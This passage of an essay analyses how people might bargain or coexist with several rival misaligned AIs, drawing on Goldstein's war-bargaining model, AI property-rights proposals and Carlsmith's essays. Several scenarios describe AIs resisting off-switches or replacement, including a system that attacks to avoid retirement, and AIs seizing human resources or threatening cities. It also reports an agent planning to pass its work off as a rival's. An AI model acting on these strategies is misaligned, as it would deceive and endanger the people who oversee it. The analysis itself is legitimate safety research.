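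*A Common-Sense Case* argues that even a modest mismatch between people and AIs could keep people from exploiting a rivalry between the AIs. In its analogy, a tribe meets two industrial nations that hate each other far more than they hate the tribe. The tribe tries to play them off against each other by offering to guide one of them to local resources. But the nations' representatives talk constantly, while the tribe sees them only now and then. One nation mentions the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another negotiation, and the other responds with a better offer. Although they have no loyalty to each other, the two nations agree to share the territory without the tribe present.

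A numerical example shows how much depends on the speed of negotiation. People own 60 units of resources. Two machines acting together could seize them, destroying 10 and keeping 25 each.

1. People offer the first machine 30 units for its protection.
2. The second machine offers it 35 of the 50 units they could seize together.
3. People turn to the second machine, which now expects only 15, and offer it 20. They would keep 40.

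If the machines attack before people can make the third move, people keep nothing. The example assumes that either machine could protect people against the other and would keep its promise to do so.

*A Common-Sense Case* also repeats a more abstract argument that better reasoners should reason more alike, so superintelligences could predict one another well enough to cooperate without communicating. Present models don't support this argument, since Anthropic's near-identical agents all defected at the same time. Similarity helps only if the agents recognise it and treat it as a reason to cooperate.

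Agreements between AIs might also be less precise than this argument requires. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that a utility function will fully describe an AGI's values, or that an AGI will always know whether another has shown it the real code. Machines that can't verify one another may need simple public rules, which could also protect people.

According to *The case for AI property rights*, violent seizure is unattractive even when it would be easy, because everyone fears being next if it becomes normal. Suppose a machine has 200 units of its own and could take 10 more from people. If robbing them raised the chance of losing everything to another robber by more than 5 percentage points, the machine should leave people alone. A fair objection is that seizing from the weak may not make seizing from the strong any more normal. But a machine that expects to fall behind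 its rivals may one day be among the weak, so it has a reason to want a rule against seizure that protects everyone.

### Bargaining with several AIs at once

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein used Fearon's theory to study war between people and AIs. He assumed that the AIs had goals that conflicted with people's, reasoned strategically and had roughly human-level power. The theory wouldn't apply to vastly stronger AIs, because they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. He concluded that three causes of war would be especially strong.

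Disagreement about who would win could prevent people and AIs from reaching a deal. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's test results into a probability of military victory, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein expected people to be overconfident, because many would regard AIs as docile tools. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of whatever the two sides are disputing. If both think the odds are even, each expects to get 40% by fighting, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But if people put their own chance of victory at 90% while the AIs put theirs at 50%, people will want at least 72% and the AIs at least 40%. Those demands add up to more than 100%, so no split would satisfy both sides.

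The other causes of conflict concern commitments. AIs may gain power quickly and in sudden jumps, which gives people a reason to attack early. Many of the likely disputes would also be about power itself. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later dispute, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people in those disputes.

Finally, the two sides may find it hard to limit a war once it starts. Goldstein's payoffs are 0.4 each if both fight a limited war and 0.1 each if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human enemies base that expectation on focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the ban on nuclear weapons. These usually work only if both sides have something similar to lose. AIs may have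 no civilians, cities or territory, so a rule that protects human civilians might protect nothing of theirs.

Goldstein thought his analysis applied to a single AI or to many acting together, but his conditions change if the AIs are also rivals. People would have to guess who would join whom, and ten AIs could form 1,023 sides, counting those with one member. But rival AIs might understand one another's strength better than people could. An AI that wanted people's trust could warn them about a competitor, although it might exaggerate the danger to start a war that suited it.

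Rivalry between AIs would make shifts in power harder to prevent. People might persuade a lone AI to limit its self-improvement, but an AI with rivals would fall behind if it kept such a promise and the others didn't. Focal points, the obvious terms on which opponents can settle, may be easier to find, though mainly for the machines. All of them would have data centres and chip factories to lose, so they could agree to spare these without agreeing to spare hospitals.

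Goldstein saw diversity among AIs as a safeguard. Twenty men could overpower one man with six bullets, but only if they coordinate, and AIs that think in very different ways may find that difficult. He also recommended AIs that analyse information as people do, to reduce disagreement about the odds. These proposals conflict, because AIs that all think like people would probably also understand one another more easily.

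He also proposed increasing trade between people and AIs, since war is less likely between parties that profit from peace. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argued that under present law people and AIs are probably in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disempower or destroy the other first. They proposed giving AIs the basic private rights that corporations already have, including the rights to make contracts and own property. Rivalry between AIs could strengthen this proposal at first, because an AI that profits from human customers has a reason to defend them. The proposal would weaken if AIs later became one another's best customers.

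### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Conflicting goals often lead to something milder than extermination. One hopeful argument draws on examples from nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because both species benefit, as the wolves keep other predators away and find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People protect bees because bees pollinate crops. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. A misaligned AI might likewise cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. On this view, greater ability doesn't make extermination more likely, because it also makes avoidance and cooperation easier.

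Greater ability can change whether a machine avoids people or removes them, even if it reduces the resources needed for both in the same proportion, because the gain from removing people doesn't shrink. Suppose people occupy land worth 20 units of resources to a machine. Removing them would use 30 units and avoiding them would use 5, so the machine avoids them. If both amounts fall by nine-tenths, removing people brings a net gain of 17 units, while avoiding them still loses half a unit.

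The examples also tend to involve animals that people can't replace or have no reason to remove. People would need bees less if a cheap machine could pollinate crops. Rodriguez, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, described a period when superintelligences might coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. The two would be cooperating, but the result would be a robot economy that no longer needed the workers. Kokotajlo expected people to die out by default because the machines could pursue their goals better without them, not because of any hatred.

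People ignore far more species than they exploit, but that count is also misleading, because people have destroyed many rainforest species they were ignoring. And avoidance may require the weaker side to do all the moving, as when Reynolds's last survivors leave the galaxy to the greenfly.

Rivalry makes a machine's indifference less safe for people. A lone maximiser might leave a forest standing for centuries because better ore lay elsewhere. But if the greenfly terraforming machines were about to take the forest, the maximiser would have a reason to clear it first. Rivalry could also give people more time, if attacking them would leave either machine exposed to the other. Nature offers good evidence that coexistence is possible, but it doesn't show how often powerful machines would choose it.

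### Harm to bystanders

A war between machines could kill a great many people, even if it had nothing to do with them. Goldstein noted that data centres may be in cities, so people could not attack the AIs there without causing enormous casualties. A rival machine might launch the same attack without caring about the casualties. Machines would also fight over electricity and communications, which people need to pump water and distribute food.

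A war might begin before any machine attacked. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* warns that the mere expectation of an AI takeover could destabilise a world in which several countries have nuclear weapons. Suppose a government thinks a foreign AI has a 60% chance of taking everything from it. A first strike would stop the AI but start a war that would destroy half of what the country has. The country would keep 40% on average if it waited and 50% if it struck, so the government strikes. Even if its estimate is right, there is a 40% chance that the takeover would never have happened. Governments would face this decision more often if several AIs were approaching that level of power.

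Threats are a different danger, and the people most at risk are those whose protectors care about them. The greenfly would gain nothing from a paperclip maximiser by threatening a city, because the maximiser would not give up a single paperclip to save it. An AI that served people might give up a great deal. If it would surrender 10 units of resources to save the city, and carrying out the threat would use up 1 unit of the greenfly's, the greenfly would gain on average as long as the AI gave in more than one time in 11. An AI that always refused would give its enemies less reason to make threats, but people would suffer whenever an enemy misjudged it and carried one out. Giving the AI a surrogate goal could redirect such threats at something harmless, if the enemy believed the AI had that goal.

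People could also try to deter attacks themselves. Goldstein revived the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a list of what would be destroyed in return for each attack. Goldstein's version matches each human city with a computing centre that people would destroy. This would work only if people knew which machine was responsible. One of Anthropic's agents planned to pass its own work off as a rival's. A machine that did the same after destroying a city might trick people into destroying its rival's computers.

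### Decent treatment of agents with different values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how people should treat AIs whose values they don't share. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, he argued that people should be "nicer than Clippy", Clippy being the nickname for the paperclip maximiser. He objected to the idea that people are just maximisers with a different goal. Most human ethical traditions also give some weight to what others want, and tell people to respect one another's lives, property and freedom even when they have the power not to.

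Carlsmith's main example is a group of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, treat their neighbours well, and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would tolerate them, as it tolerates stamp collectors. He then imagined that they become richer and more numerous than everyone else by honest means, and will eventually turn most of the galaxies into paperclips while leaving other people safe and well provided for. He thought this would be a catastrophic waste. But it would not be an attack, and it would not justify the violence people may use in self-defence.

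The paperclip maximiser usually combines two separate fears, that AIs will kill people and that they will use the future badly. If people treat every AI with different values as an enemy, they lose the chance to deal peacefully with those that would keep to a fair division. Carlsmith therefore thought that AIs whose interests matter morally should have some influence over a society they share with people. He was inclined to tolerate even AIs that might not be conscious, but his tolerance did not cover murder, slavery or torture, including the torture of digital minds on a private computer.

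Yudkowsky and Soares expressed similar sympathies in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, comparing love for friends and neighbours with love for whatever alien minds people may build or meet. They thought rushing to build superintelligence would ruin such hopes. They disagree with Carlsmith mostly about whether AIs and people will have comparable power for long enough for tolerance to be useful in practice. Carlsmith thought there might well be crucial stages when they do. He added that real misaligned AIs may be nothing like his law-abiding group, and that basic rights alone wouldn't preserve love or joy if nobody powerful cared about them.

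A true paperclip maximiser would respond to a better offer, but it would not be grateful for kindness. The outdated system in the battle royale attacks with a 1 in 100 chance of success because it would otherwise be replaced and have no chance of achieving its goal. If people credibly promised to devote 2% of the contested resources to that goal, it would do better to accept retirement, and it might protect its share by reporting a rival's plot. People would have to offer least while machines are weak. Such promises are hard to believe, though, because people would have to keep them after the machine had lost any means of enforcing them.
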